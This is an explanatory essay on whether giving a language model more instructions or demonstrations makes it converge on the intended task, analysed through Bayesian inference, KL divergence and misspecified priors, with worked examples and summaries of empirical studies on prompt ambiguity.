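# Does more specification converge on the intended behaviour when a model's prior is wrong?

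## Prompts as evidence about the intended task

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a huge body of text. People give the model a task by writing a prompt. The specification is everything they supply to convey the task, such as instructions, requirements, background context, and demonstrations, which are worked input-output pairs. A prompt changes the model's behaviour without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call this change in behaviour in-context learning.

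When the first attempt fails, as it often does, the user adds a detail or an example and expects the next answer to be closer to what they meant. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) collects such messages from undergraduates, including "no i mean without using boolean". Whether the addition helps depends on which tasks the model can infer from a prompt at all, and on how it weighs the evidence in the prompt.

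Results from studies of users are mixed. *Commenting with Copilot* (2026) describes earlier work in which Copilot, a code-writing assistant, solved about half of the introductory programming problems it was given at the first attempt, and rewording the problem description fixed many of the rest. However, researchers wrote those rewordings, and beginners often struggled to express their intent and decide what to change. In *Vibe Interventions*, Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised experiment with 300 people who wanted to walk more, eat better or spend less time on screens. Four groups of 60 received an app that a model had generated for them, and two of those groups could revise it in plain language. Being able to revise the app had no detectable effect on how people rated the result, and those who revised more were less satisfied. For *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and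 colleagues, 2026), students submitted 194 ChatGPT conversations and reported failure 2.5 times as often for conversations of several turns as for single exchanges.

Neither correlation shows that revising does harm, since people keep revising when the results are bad. The studies also don't identify why the results are bad. Users may be unable to put their intention into words, the words may fit several intentions, or the model may miss the right one even when the prompt is clear.

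"Converge" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the model's behaviour stops changing as the prompt gains detail, that it matches what the user wants on the inputs shown in the prompt, or that it matches on every input, which is the intended task in the full sense. Suppose a user wants the largest city of each country and gives two demonstrations, France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo. A model that answers with capitals agrees with both, and would agree with any number of further demonstrations in which the capital is also the largest city. Its behaviour is stable and correct on every input shown, but for Canada it answers Ottawa when the user wants Toronto. A model could also settle on capitals even after seeing Turkey → Istanbul, in which case its behaviour is stable but wrong on one of the demonstrations.

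*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) uses the term task ambiguity for cases where more than one task fits the instructions or examples. Benchmark designers work hard to remove this ambiguity, but everyday users mostly do not, and they may discover it only when an unusual input arrives.

### Bayes' rule with two candidate tasks

The natural mathematics for inferring a task from evidence is Bayes' rule. A learner starts with a hypothesis space, the set of tasks it treats as possible, and a prior, the probability it gives each of them before it sees the specification. The tasks with more than zero prior probability form the prior's support. (For continuous families, a task also counts if hypotheses with prior probability lie arbitrarily near it.) Each task gives some probability to the evidence actually observed, and that number is its likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies the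 two:

posterior probability of a task ∝ prior probability × likelihood

The sign ∝ means that the products still need rescaling so that they add up to one.

For the two tasks above, we assume a prior of 0.9 for "capital" and 0.1 for "largest city", since lists of countries with their capitals are common in text. Demonstrations can contain mistakes, so we also assume that, under either task, a demonstration shows the right answer with probability 0.95 and, where the two tasks disagree, the other task's answer with probability 0.01.

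| Demonstrations so far | "Capital" | "Largest city" | Probability of "Toronto" for Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| France → Paris | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Japan → Tokyo added | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Turkey → Istanbul added | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The last column is the posterior prediction, the average of the two tasks' predictions weighted by their posterior probabilities. Paris and Tokyo are equally probable under both tasks, so they don't change the odds between the tasks, and neither would fifty more demonstrations like them. Istanbul is 95 times as probable under "largest city" as under the other task, so it changes the odds from 9 to 1 against the intended task to more than 10 to 1 in its favour. Another example like it would raise them to about 1,000 to 1.

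Researchers have built test prompts on this pattern. In one task from *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024), most demonstrations fit both "add a certain number of tokens" and "multiply the number of tokens", and only one example shows which rule is correct.

### Log loss and KL divergence

To extend this toy learner to a language model, we need log loss, the quantity that training minimises. Log loss scores a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, a forecaster who gives heads 50% before every flip has a loss of 1 bit per flip, because −log₂ 0.5 = 1. A forecaster who gives heads 80% loses 0.32 bits when heads comes up and 2.32 bits when tails does, which averages to 0.72 bits per flip, the lowest average any forecast can achieve on this coin.

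The difference between the two forecasters, 0.28 bits per flip, is a KL divergence: the average extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the data come from another. For a true distribution p and a forecast q,

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero only when p and q agree. It is infinite if q gives no probability to something that p can produce.

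KL divergence also sets the speed of Bayesian learning. If the two hypotheses are "80% heads" and "50% heads", and the first is true, each flip adds an average of 0.28 bits to the log odds in favour of the first. Starting from even odds, it typically takes about 36 flips to reach 1,000 to 1. Hypotheses that make nearly the same predictions take far longer to separate, and no amount of data can separate them if their predictions are identical.

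### Why training on many sources gives Bayesian prediction

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) derives the link between log loss and Bayes' rule for networks with memory, and *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) applies it to prompting. In each round of training, the trainer draws a task at random, with some tasks more common than others, and uses it to generate a sequence. The network predicts each token from the ones before it, without being told which task generated them, and the trainer adjusts the weights to lower the log loss.

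Pooled over all tasks, the sequences follow a mixture, ξ(x) = Σ P(task) P(x | task). The network has its own distribution over sequences, π. Its expected log loss is the loss that ξ itself would incur plus KL(ξ‖π). Training cannot touch the first term. The second is never negative and vanishes only when π equals ξ, so lowering the loss pushes the network's predictions towards those of the mixture. By the ordinary rules of conditional probability, the mixture predicts the next token like this:

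ξ(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, task) × P(task | context)

This is the weighted average that produced the 0.87 for Toronto. The second factor is the posterior; its prior is how often each task appeared in training, and nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the network to get it.

The argument holds only if the network is expressive enough to represent ξ and training converges. Genewein and colleagues add that the mixture of tasks is unknown for frontier models, and that limited data, imperfect optimisation and unfamiliar inputs can all make a model deviate from the ideal. They still expect better models to come closer to it.

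On small problems, trained transformers can match exact Bayesian predictors very closely. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on sequences of coin flips. One model saw only coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, while the other saw coins with any bias from 0 to 1. Feder and Urbanke then gave both models identical test sequences, all from coins with one of the first model's two biases. After 256 predictions, the model with the narrower prior had lost 2.293 bits less in total. For two exact Bayesian predictors with those priors, the difference is 2.290 bits. Such agreement is not guaranteed in general, and trained transformers depart from the Bayesian prediction on some tasks outside their training.

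The Bayesian account describes behaviour. Ortega and colleagues write that the trained system acts "as if" it had a probabilistic model. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the inference amortised, meaning that the network learns the inference rule once, during training, and a forward pass then approximates the rule's output without going through an explicit list of hypotheses. A network may still represent something like posterior weights internally. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) proves that hidden states of a suitable form, which can carry such weights, are enough to produce the Bayesian prediction. This result concerns what transformers can represent, and the Bayesian account does not depend on it.

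### In-context learning as implicit inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) used this idea to explain in-context learning in large models in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They wanted to explain why GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could complete "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish" although nobody had trained it to learn from examples. Their answer is that documents have hidden themes, or latent concepts. To predict biographies well, a model must infer that the text is a biography, where a nationality tends to follow a name. A prompt made of names and nationalities is then evidence for the same latent concept.

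One obstacle is that prompts do not look like documents. Hardly any biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues modelled each concept as a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unobserved states and emits a token from each. They proved that inference still works despite these abrupt joins under a condition they call distinguishability. For every rival concept, the KL divergence between its predictions and those of the intended concept, summed over the tokens of one example, must exceed an error term that the joins contribute. The model's error then falls to the lowest achievable as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the prompt's concept belongs to the family that generated the training data, which makes the model what statisticians call well-specified. A learner is misspecified when its hypothesis space does not contain the process that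 produced the evidence.

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic data from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and the length of each one. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five random concepts outside the training family. In some settings, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, and recovered only as more were added. They suggest that the unnatural format of the prompts initially interferes with the model's predictions.

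*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account from toy domains to large language models, where it is harder to test. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out that nobody knows the true posterior for natural language, so good performance alone is not enough to distinguish Bayesian inference from a learned shortcut.

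*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) studies prompts whose demonstrations come from one of several types of numerical function, such as straight lines or more complicated curves. Under squared error, a model's total error splits into two parts, the Bayes gap and the posterior variance. The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal Bayesian predictor, and better training shrinks it. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for the ideal predictor after seeing the prompt, so only more context can reduce it.

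For that ideal predictor, they prove that the error from mistaking the type of task falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations. The main condition is that each demonstration, on average, favours the true type over every wrong one by at least some fixed amount. The true type's prior probability α enters the bound only through the factor (1 − α)/α, so the number of extra demonstrations a rare type needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. In their experiments, a transformer trained on two families of functions came close to matching a predictor that knew the family in advance after seeing only a few examples.

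### When belief reaches the intended task

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) considers a well-specified learner, a Bayesian mixture over a countable list of possible sources that includes the true one. The mixture's probability for any sequence is a sum with one term per source. If the true source has prior weight w, one of those terms is w times the true source's probability, so the mixture's probability is never less than that. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total extra log loss is at most log(1/w), however long the sequence runs. A task with a prior of one in a thousand adds at most about 10 bits of loss, and one with a prior of one in a million adds at most about 20. Since the total is finite, the predictions must approach those of the true source. For continuous families, the total grows, but only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

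A poor prior therefore causes only a modest, one-off loss in prediction accuracy, but the guarantee covers only predictions along the sequence that actually arrives. If the user lists only countries whose capital is also their largest city, the learner predicts every demonstration as well as it would if it knew the true task, and its posterior stays at 0.9 for "capital". Ortega and colleagues make the general point that predictions converge even where the posterior does not. Zhao applies this to prompts, where many rules can agree on every example shown but disagree about the query, so that the prior determines the answer.

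Belief itself converges only if the evidence distinguishes the candidates. Joseph Doob proved the classical result in 1949, and *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a full proof. The theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source and that different hypotheses imply different distributions for the data. As observations accumulate, the posterior then concentrates on the true hypothesis, except possibly when that hypothesis lies in a set with total prior probability zero. If the candidates form a finite list, each with positive probability, that set is empty. For prompts, this means that if the intended task has positive prior probability and the demonstrations keep distinguishing it from its rivals, belief converges on the intended task, and so does behaviour on inputs the prompt never showed.

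The exception matters because Doob's theorem does not identify the hypotheses for which it holds, a drawback that *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) singles out. Miller notes that in infinite-dimensional problems the set of failures can be very large, even under a seemingly sensible prior. In an extreme case that Miller repeats from the theorem's critics, the prior puts all its weight on a single hypothesis. The theorem still applies, but the learner keeps to that hypothesis whatever the evidence.

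## Three ways a model's expectations can be wrong

Doob's theorem and Hutter's bound both assume that the learner has the intended task among its hypotheses and reads the evidence correctly. A language model can violate these assumptions in three ways.

A model may give the intended task too little prior weight. Someone filling in a spreadsheet wants dates in year-day-month order and types "4 March 2026 → 2026-04-03". A model can produce this format, but year-month-day is far more common in text.

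The intended task may also be missing from the model's hypothesis space. Suppose a family has invented a card game, and one of them pastes in a few scored hands and asks the model to score the next one. If the family's rules aren't among those the model treats as possible, the intended task has a prior of zero. Bayes' rule keeps its probability at zero however many scored hands follow, so the model has to infer some other task.

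Finally, the model may attach the wrong likelihood to the evidence. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers" and means "reply". In the code that models train on, "revert" mostly means "undo". The model then treats the phrase as evidence for undoing something, even if it gives plenty of prior weight to drafting a reply.

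Bayes' rule in logarithms shows where each error enters. For the intended task against a single rival,

log posterior odds = log prior odds + Σ log [P(evidence | intended task) / P(evidence | rival)]

where the sum runs over the separate pieces of evidence in the prompt. A rare task starts with a large negative number in the first term, and a missing task starts at minus infinity. A misread phrase leaves the first term alone and puts a wrong number into the sum.

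### When the intended task is merely unlikely

A nat is the unit of evidence when using natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. Suppose each demonstration favours the intended task by 0.5 nats on average, which multiplies its odds by about 1.65. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, the log odds start at −6.9, and it takes about 14 demonstrations to reach even odds, where the log odds are zero. If the prior odds are 1 to 1,000,000, the log odds start at −13.8, and it takes about 28 demonstrations.

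At even odds, the rival still has half the probability. About nine more demonstrations raise the odds to 99 to 1, whichever prior the user started from. More specification works here, and its only drawback is modest extra length, since a task that is a thousand times rarer needs only 14 more demonstrations.

The strength of each demonstration matters at least as much as the prior. In the earlier example of capitals and largest cities, Turkey → Istanbul was 95 times as probable under the intended task as under its rival (about 4.6 nats of evidence). Two demonstrations that strong would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 against the intended task into about 9 to 1 in favour.

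These counts are optimistic for real models, because each further example tends to add less than the one before. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* fits the log posterior odds after N examples with the formula b + γN^(1−α). Here b is the log prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly returns diminish. Setting α to zero gives back the simple calculation. The last column below uses α = 0.3, chosen only for illustration, and keeps γ at 0.5.

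| Prior odds | Demonstrations to even odds | To 99 to 1 | To even odds with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 14 | 23 | 43 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | 28 | 37 | 115 |

Under diminishing returns, squaring the odds against a task more than doubles the prompt length needed to overcome them, but a long enough prompt still does. The formula fit well for open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same form to a task where a model must infer a graph's structure from context. It proposes that b falls as the hypothesis becomes more complex. If that holds for everyday prompts, a rule with several exceptions starts at a greater disadvantage than a plain one and needs more examples to overcome it.

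With a short prompt, the user sees the rival task's answers whether the intended task is very rare in the model's prior or missing from it. Even if the task is only rare, ten demonstrations worth 0.5 nats each raise its odds from 1:1,000,000 to only about 1:6,700.

Something like this may explain how AI agents behaved in *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark that supplies a rule in context and checks whether the agent follows it. In the puzzle game 2048, where the player merges numbered tiles, agents succeeded far more often with rules that match the game's usual aims, such as a high score, than with a rule to keep the largest tile in a corner. The corner rule may be harder to carry out, but that explanation works less well for another task, in which agents labelled the difficulty of problems. They followed rules based on the number of examples on the screen more often than a rule based on whether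 the problem's ID was odd or even. The odd-or-even rule is easy to check, but nothing on the screen suggests it.

### When words count for the wrong task

A single misreading counts against the intended task by a fixed amount. Suppose a user wants a reply, but the model assigns "revert" 100 times as much probability in a request to undo something as in a request for a reply. The word then counts 4.6 nats against the intended task, and about nine demonstrations at 0.5 nats each offset it. Tong and colleagues show that repeating the instruction next to every demonstration doesn't increase that amount in their model, because the copies are one piece of evidence.

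The evidence needed to overcome the model's error does grow if each demonstration comes with a differently worded instruction that the model misreads. The model's belief then converges on the intended task only if the demonstrations add evidence for it faster than the misread instructions remove it. If each demonstration contributes 0.5 nats in favour of the intended task and its instruction contributes 0.7 nats against, every added pair moves belief further from that task. A wrong likelihood can therefore prevent convergence even when the intended task has a substantial prior probability.

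Tong and colleagues also consider phrases that training never paired with the intended task. Under a strict reading of Bayes' rule, one such phrase would permanently rule out the task, because the phrase has zero likelihood under that task. They instead assume that the model extends its scoring of familiar phrases to the unfamiliar one, which gives a finite penalty. Their guarantee depends on that assumption and on the real model staying close to the extended one.

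An instruction can also be clear and detailed but belong to a different task, perhaps because someone left it in a template. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, separate how specific a description is from how reliable it is, which they define as the probability that it is about the right task. In their mathematical model, a task is five numbers that turn inputs into outputs, with some noise, and a description estimates those numbers. They measure the description's value as the number of demonstrations that would reduce the prediction error by the same amount.

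Making a task description more precise hardly helps an ideal Bayesian predictor if there is a 10% chance that the description is about the wrong task. For a predictor that has seen no demonstrations, making the description a hundred times as precise raises its value from 5.9 demonstrations to about 106 if it is certain to be about the right task, but only from 4.1 to 4.7 if there is a 10% chance that it isn't. The average squared error is 50 with no information, and that 10% chance keeps it above 9.5 however precise the description is.

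Demonstrations remove much of this ceiling because they show whether the description fits. After 100 demonstrations, the same doubtful description is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. Users who add detail to an instruction therefore do little to reduce the risk that it describes a different task, but a few examples let the model check whether it fits.

A model can also be wrong about how much weight to give descriptions. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on data in which one description in ten was irrelevant, then tested them on data in which every description was relevant. The transformers gave descriptions only about 0.88 of full weight and obtained 60% of the value an ideal predictor would have obtained.

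Large language models can do better when the prompt states how reliable a description is. In a test on estimating the mean of a series of numbers, the prompt said the description had a 10% chance of being wrong. That description was worth 5.0 demonstrations to an ideal predictor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched that value when they could reason step by step, but without reasoning the value was only about 1 demonstration. Ordinary instructions don't state their chance of being wrong, so a model has to guess it.

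### When the demonstrations fit two tasks

A learner with a perfectly accurate prior and correct likelihoods can still fail if the evidence is ambiguous. In the earlier example, pairs such as Japan → Tokyo and France → Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", so the prior determines the answer no matter how many such pairs the user adds. Tong and colleagues contrast these two pairs with Australia → Sydney, which rules out "capital" unless the example is a mistake, because Australia's capital is Canberra.

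Statisticians use the term identifiability for Doob's condition that different hypotheses predict different data. Whether a prompt meets this condition depends on which inputs the user shows. If the spreadsheet user gives 5 May 2026 → 2026-05-05, the example is correct but fits both date formats.

The same thing happens with software requirements. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026) considers a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, which leaves open what to do with a negative radius. An example with radius 3.5 gives the same result under every reading, but an example with radius −2 separates a program that raises an error from one that returns −33.51. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for 40 programming tasks, each with one such open point, and 42.7% of the sets contained no test that could distinguish the two readings. A user can therefore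 supply many correct examples, or ask a model for them, and still not settle which reading is intended.

Tong and colleagues measured how much the choice of examples matters for two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 30 billion and 235 billion parameters. The prompt listed countries with a sport for each, and the model had to supply the sport for a new country. Identifying examples used distinctive national or traditional sports, while ambiguous examples used sports that had some link to the country but fit several possible rules. Both conditions used the same test countries.

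| Demonstrations | 30B, ambiguous | 30B, identifying | 235B, ambiguous | 235B, identifying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Accuracy rose steeply with identifying examples and barely changed, or fell slightly, with ambiguous ones. The gap was smaller on a second task, which matched companies with people such as their founders. With eight examples, the smaller model scored 0.99 when they were identifying and 0.82 when they were ambiguous, while the larger model scored 0.85 and 0.65. The larger model scored 0.94 with two identifying examples, so adding more did not always help.

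The experiment is limited because each pool held only ten pairs and the pools may differ in more than ambiguity. For instance, examples that look like "most popular sport" could be positive evidence for the wrong rule.

A control experiment with arithmetic avoids this problem. Three tasks (addition, subtraction and multiplication, with results taken modulo 17) all turn the pair (0, 0) into 0, so that example gives no evidence about which task is intended. Other inputs give three different answers and carry 5.4 nats of evidence each on average. When a quarter of the demonstrations were informative, an exact Bayesian learner's average error about the task fell from 0.50 after one demonstration to 0.01 after 16. Small transformers trained on the problem also improved faster with more informative examples, but their error fell much more slowly. It was still 0.29 after 16 demonstrations and 0.05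 after 64.

### What models prefer when the examples leave a choice

Ambiguous examples can reveal a model's prior if the prior determines how the model interprets them. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) used such examples to study two versions of GPT-3 in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. In one set-up, the examples labelled 1 were positive film reviews and those labelled 0 were negative restaurant reviews, so the label could stand for sentiment or for topic. The researchers then tested the models on texts where the two rules give different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

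Both models strongly preferred sentiment to most alternatives, including topic, length and punctuation. Their preferences differed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. On these, the original GPT-3 tended towards superficial features, such as shared words, while a version trained further to follow instructions preferred the meaning-based task that the dataset was built for. The further training had apparently changed which task the model assumed.

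Si and colleagues next tried to steer the models towards the feature they disfavoured. The instruction-trained version's predictions agreed with that feature 30.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no preference. Replacing eight of the 16 demonstrations with ones that fit only the intended feature raised this by 21.1 points, to about 52%. Adding a short explanation to each demonstration raised it more, to about 64%.

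By the arithmetic above, eight separating examples should overcome a moderate prior if the model reads them properly. But their effect varied widely between features, which the averages don't show. Separating examples added 37 points when the intended feature was whether a text came from fiction or from government documents, but less than one point when it was whether a sentence contained a negation. That failure could come from a very low prior, weak use of the labels or trouble detecting the feature, and the experiment can't distinguish between them. The models are several generations old, so the figures are useful mainly as an early measurement of the problem.

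### When every sample agrees

Giving a model the same ambiguous prompt several times can reveal the ambiguity, because the answers may differ. This is less likely the more strongly the model favours one reading. If the intended reading has a probability of 10% and each sample follows one reading at random, ten samples all miss it 35% of the time. If the probability is 0.1%, they all miss it 99% of the time.

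*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) tested this on programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. One task in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude returned the largest number every time, but the benchmark's tests require the largest whole number.

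For their main experiment, Richter and Papadakis used versions of the benchmark descriptions that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and sampled ten programs for each. Depending on the model and the type of change, all ten programs behaved identically on 50% to 73% of the altered MBPP tasks. On 23% to 55% of the tasks, all ten agreed on behaviour that failed the tests, compared with 10% to 16% for the original descriptions. They call this detrimental semantic collapse, and without the tests it looks the same as agreement on the right program.

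Some of these failures have other causes. No program can satisfy all the requirements in the contradictory descriptions. On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the rate of wrong agreement was already high and hardly changed when information was removed, which suggests that the failures came more from difficulty than from misreading. The rise on MBPP is better evidence that models silently settle on one reading.

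Asking questions only when samples disagree also misses errors that all the samples share. Richter and Papadakis simulated this with GPT-4.1-mini on the ambiguous MBPP tasks, with another model, which knew the true intent, playing the user. The share of correct programs rose from 36% to 51%, still far below the 76% that the model reached with the original descriptions. Over the same dialogues, the share of tasks on which all samples agreed on a wrong program rose from 23% to 49%, partly because the questions came from differences between the model's own samples. If two wrong programs differ only in an edge case, the question is about the edge case, and the answer makes the model more consistent without correcting the main mistake.

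Disagreement is still informative when it occurs. In the same study, average inconsistency was 2.8 times as high with the altered descriptions as with the originals. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) also finds that ambiguous requirements increase variation, both within one model and between models, and suggests that developers compare several solutions. Comparing solutions from different models seems more promising than comparing solutions from one model, because models with different priors are less likely to make the same unstated choice. Mitsui cites results on Orchid, the benchmark used in that paper, in which two programs from one model behaved differently on 28% of inputs and two programs from different models on 57%.

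Even so, identical answers can come from different readings. In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) use the example of asking which building is the tallest in the world. Measuring to the tip or to the highest occupied floor may give the same building, and the difference shows only in a later question. They therefore have a model list possible interpretations and measure how varied those are, without generating answers. On three benchmarks, this detected ambiguous inputs slightly better than comparing answers did, scoring 63.3 against 60.9 on a scale where guessing gives 50.

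*Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely mention the ambiguity otherwise. However, asking can also bring up many points besides the one that matters. When Mitsui had a model review only the requirement, the model named the important open point in all 30 reviews, but a typical review listed seven points, and only 17% of all the points raised concerned the important one.

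## Where belief settles when the intended task is missing

A learner's posterior probabilities always add up to one, so if its hypothesis space doesn't include the intended task, all of the probability goes to one or more wrong tasks. The scoring rule of the family's invented card game may be missing in this way.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed early on that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set of hypotheses that depends on the hypothesis space, the prior's support and the process that produced the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that for very large hypothesis spaces, under further conditions, the posterior concentrates around the nearest hypothesis, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true process. Statisticians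 call that hypothesis, or the parameter values that describe it, pseudo-true.

### Two coins, both wrong

Suppose a learner allows only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 70% of the time. The real coin lands heads 60% of the time. In nats, the divergences from the real coin are

KL(60%‖20%) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.382

KL(60%‖70%) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.023

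so the 70% coin is the nearest hypothesis.

Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 70% coin by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5, and each tail multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375. In logarithms, a head adds 1.253 nats and a tail subtracts 0.981. With 60% heads, the average is 0.6 × 1.253 − 0.4 × 0.981 = 0.359 nats per flip, which equals the difference between the two divergences. The odds grow on average by a factor of e^0.359, or about 1.43, per flip. Starting from even odds, 20 flips with 12 heads give odds of roughly 1,300 to 1.

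In about 6% of 20-flip records, there are eight heads or fewer and the 20% coin is still ahead. After 100 flips, the 20% coin is ahead in fewer than one in a thousand records.

The learner is then almost certain of a coin that does not exist. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with each other, so a hypothesis that fits the data badly can still get a high posterior probability if its rivals fit much worse. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the odds for the 70% coin are about 4 × 10^15 to 1. Yet 60 heads is more than two standard deviations below the 70 that this coin produces on average, so the count alone casts doubt on it.

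### Why the nearest hypothesis wins

The coin calculation works for any finite list of hypotheses. Take two of them, A and B, and divide the logarithm of their posterior odds by the number of observations n:

(1/n) log posterior odds = (1/n) log prior odds + (1/n) Σ log [P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)]

The prior odds are fixed, so the first term on the right shrinks to zero as n grows. The second term is an average over the observations. If the observations are independent draws from one source, this average approaches its expected value under the true process, by the law of large numbers.

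To find that expected value, write p for the true probability of an observation and p_A and p_B for the probabilities that the two hypotheses give it. Then

log (p_A/p_B) = log (p/p_B) − log (p/p_A)

B's divergence from the truth is defined as the average of log (p/p_B) under the true process, and A's is defined the same way. Each observation therefore raises the log odds for A over B, on average, by B's divergence minus A's. If A is nearer the truth, this difference is positive and the odds for A eventually pass any limit. If the list of hypotheses is finite, the same argument applies to every rival of the nearest one, so the rivals' posterior probabilities all go to zero.

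*The Bayesian Way* (2025) states this result under three conditions: every divergence is finite, one hypothesis is strictly nearest, and every hypothesis has a positive prior probability. The true process does not need to be among the hypotheses. If it is, its divergence is zero, and the result becomes ordinary convergence to the truth.

If the learner starts with odds of a million to one against the 70% coin, about 38 flips bring the odds to even on average. A low prior only delays the result, just as it does when the intended task is rare but not missing. Here, though, the extra evidence leads the learner to a wrong hypothesis.

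A learner that has settled on the 70% coin has an average extra log loss of 0.023 nats per flip compared with a forecaster who knows the real coin. That comes to about 23 nats over 1,000 flips, and it keeps growing. Hutter's bound caps a well-specified learner's total extra loss, but here it limits only the loss beyond what the nearest hypothesis incurs. At even prior odds, that excess is at most 0.69 nats in total. Unlike a low prior, a missing hypothesis therefore adds to the average loss on every prediction.

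### When more evidence makes predictions worse

The learner's prediction is a weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions, and it can be more accurate than any of them. At odds of 4 to 1 for the 70% coin, the learner gives heads a probability of 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%, which is the true probability. But the odds don't stay there, because each further flip shifts the log odds towards the 70% coin by 0.359 nats on average.

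The table shows one record of flips, starting from even odds. The first flip is a head, and 60% of the flips are heads in each later row.

| Flips | Heads | Odds for the 70% coin | Prediction for heads | Extra loss on the next flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 45.0% | 0.045 |
| 1 | 1 | 3.5 to 1 | 58.9% | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 to 1 | 62.9% | 0.002 |
| 10 | 6 | 36 to 1 | 68.7% | 0.017 |
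| 20 | 12 | 1,300 to 1 | 70.0% | 0.022 |

After a single head, the prediction is almost perfect. Nineteen more flips, with heads and tails in typical proportions, make the extra loss about 90 times as large. Similarly, a user might get good results from a short prompt and worse results after adding more examples, even if those examples are accurate.

For a learner that starts at odds of 4 to 1, evidence does harm from the beginning. Its prediction starts at 60% and rises to 66.7% if the first flip is a head or falls to 50% if it is a tail. In the long run, the prediction moves to 70%.

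From even odds, however, the long-run effect of evidence is good on average. Across all the records that the real coin can produce, the average extra loss is 0.045 nats with no flips, 0.058 after one flip, 0.054 after five and 0.023 in the limit. Short records sometimes favour the 20% coin, which is a much worse hypothesis, and longer records correct this. The good prediction after one head was partly luck, since a tail would have given 33.6%. More evidence replaces a varied set of predictions, some nearly perfect and some very bad, with one that is moderately wrong. (Someone who picked the flips instead of letting the coin produce them could keep the odds near 4 to 1, and a search for the best prompt can exploit this.)

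### What the general theorem needs

With finitely many hypotheses, the posterior concentrates on the one nearest the intended task, because the total probability of the others shrinks to zero. With infinitely many, each of the others may still become negligible relative to the nearest one, while a growing number of them together keep a large share of the posterior.

Kleijn and van der Vaart exclude this with two main conditions. First, the prior must put enough probability on hypotheses whose divergence is close to the smallest possible. Including the nearest hypothesis is not enough if the prior gives almost no weight to those around it. Second, the space must be simple enough that the rivals at a given distance can be covered by a limited number of groups, each of which the data can reject as a whole. The number of groups may grow with the amount of data, but more slowly than the evidence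 against each group. Together, these conditions determine how fast the posterior concentrates. The theorem also assumes that the observations are independent draws from one source and that the smallest divergence is finite.

Each group must include the averages of its members, which makes a wrong hypothesis space harder to handle than a right one. An average of wrong hypotheses can be closer to the truth than any single hypothesis, as the average of the two coins is at 4 to 1. When the true process is itself a hypothesis, no average can be closer to the truth.

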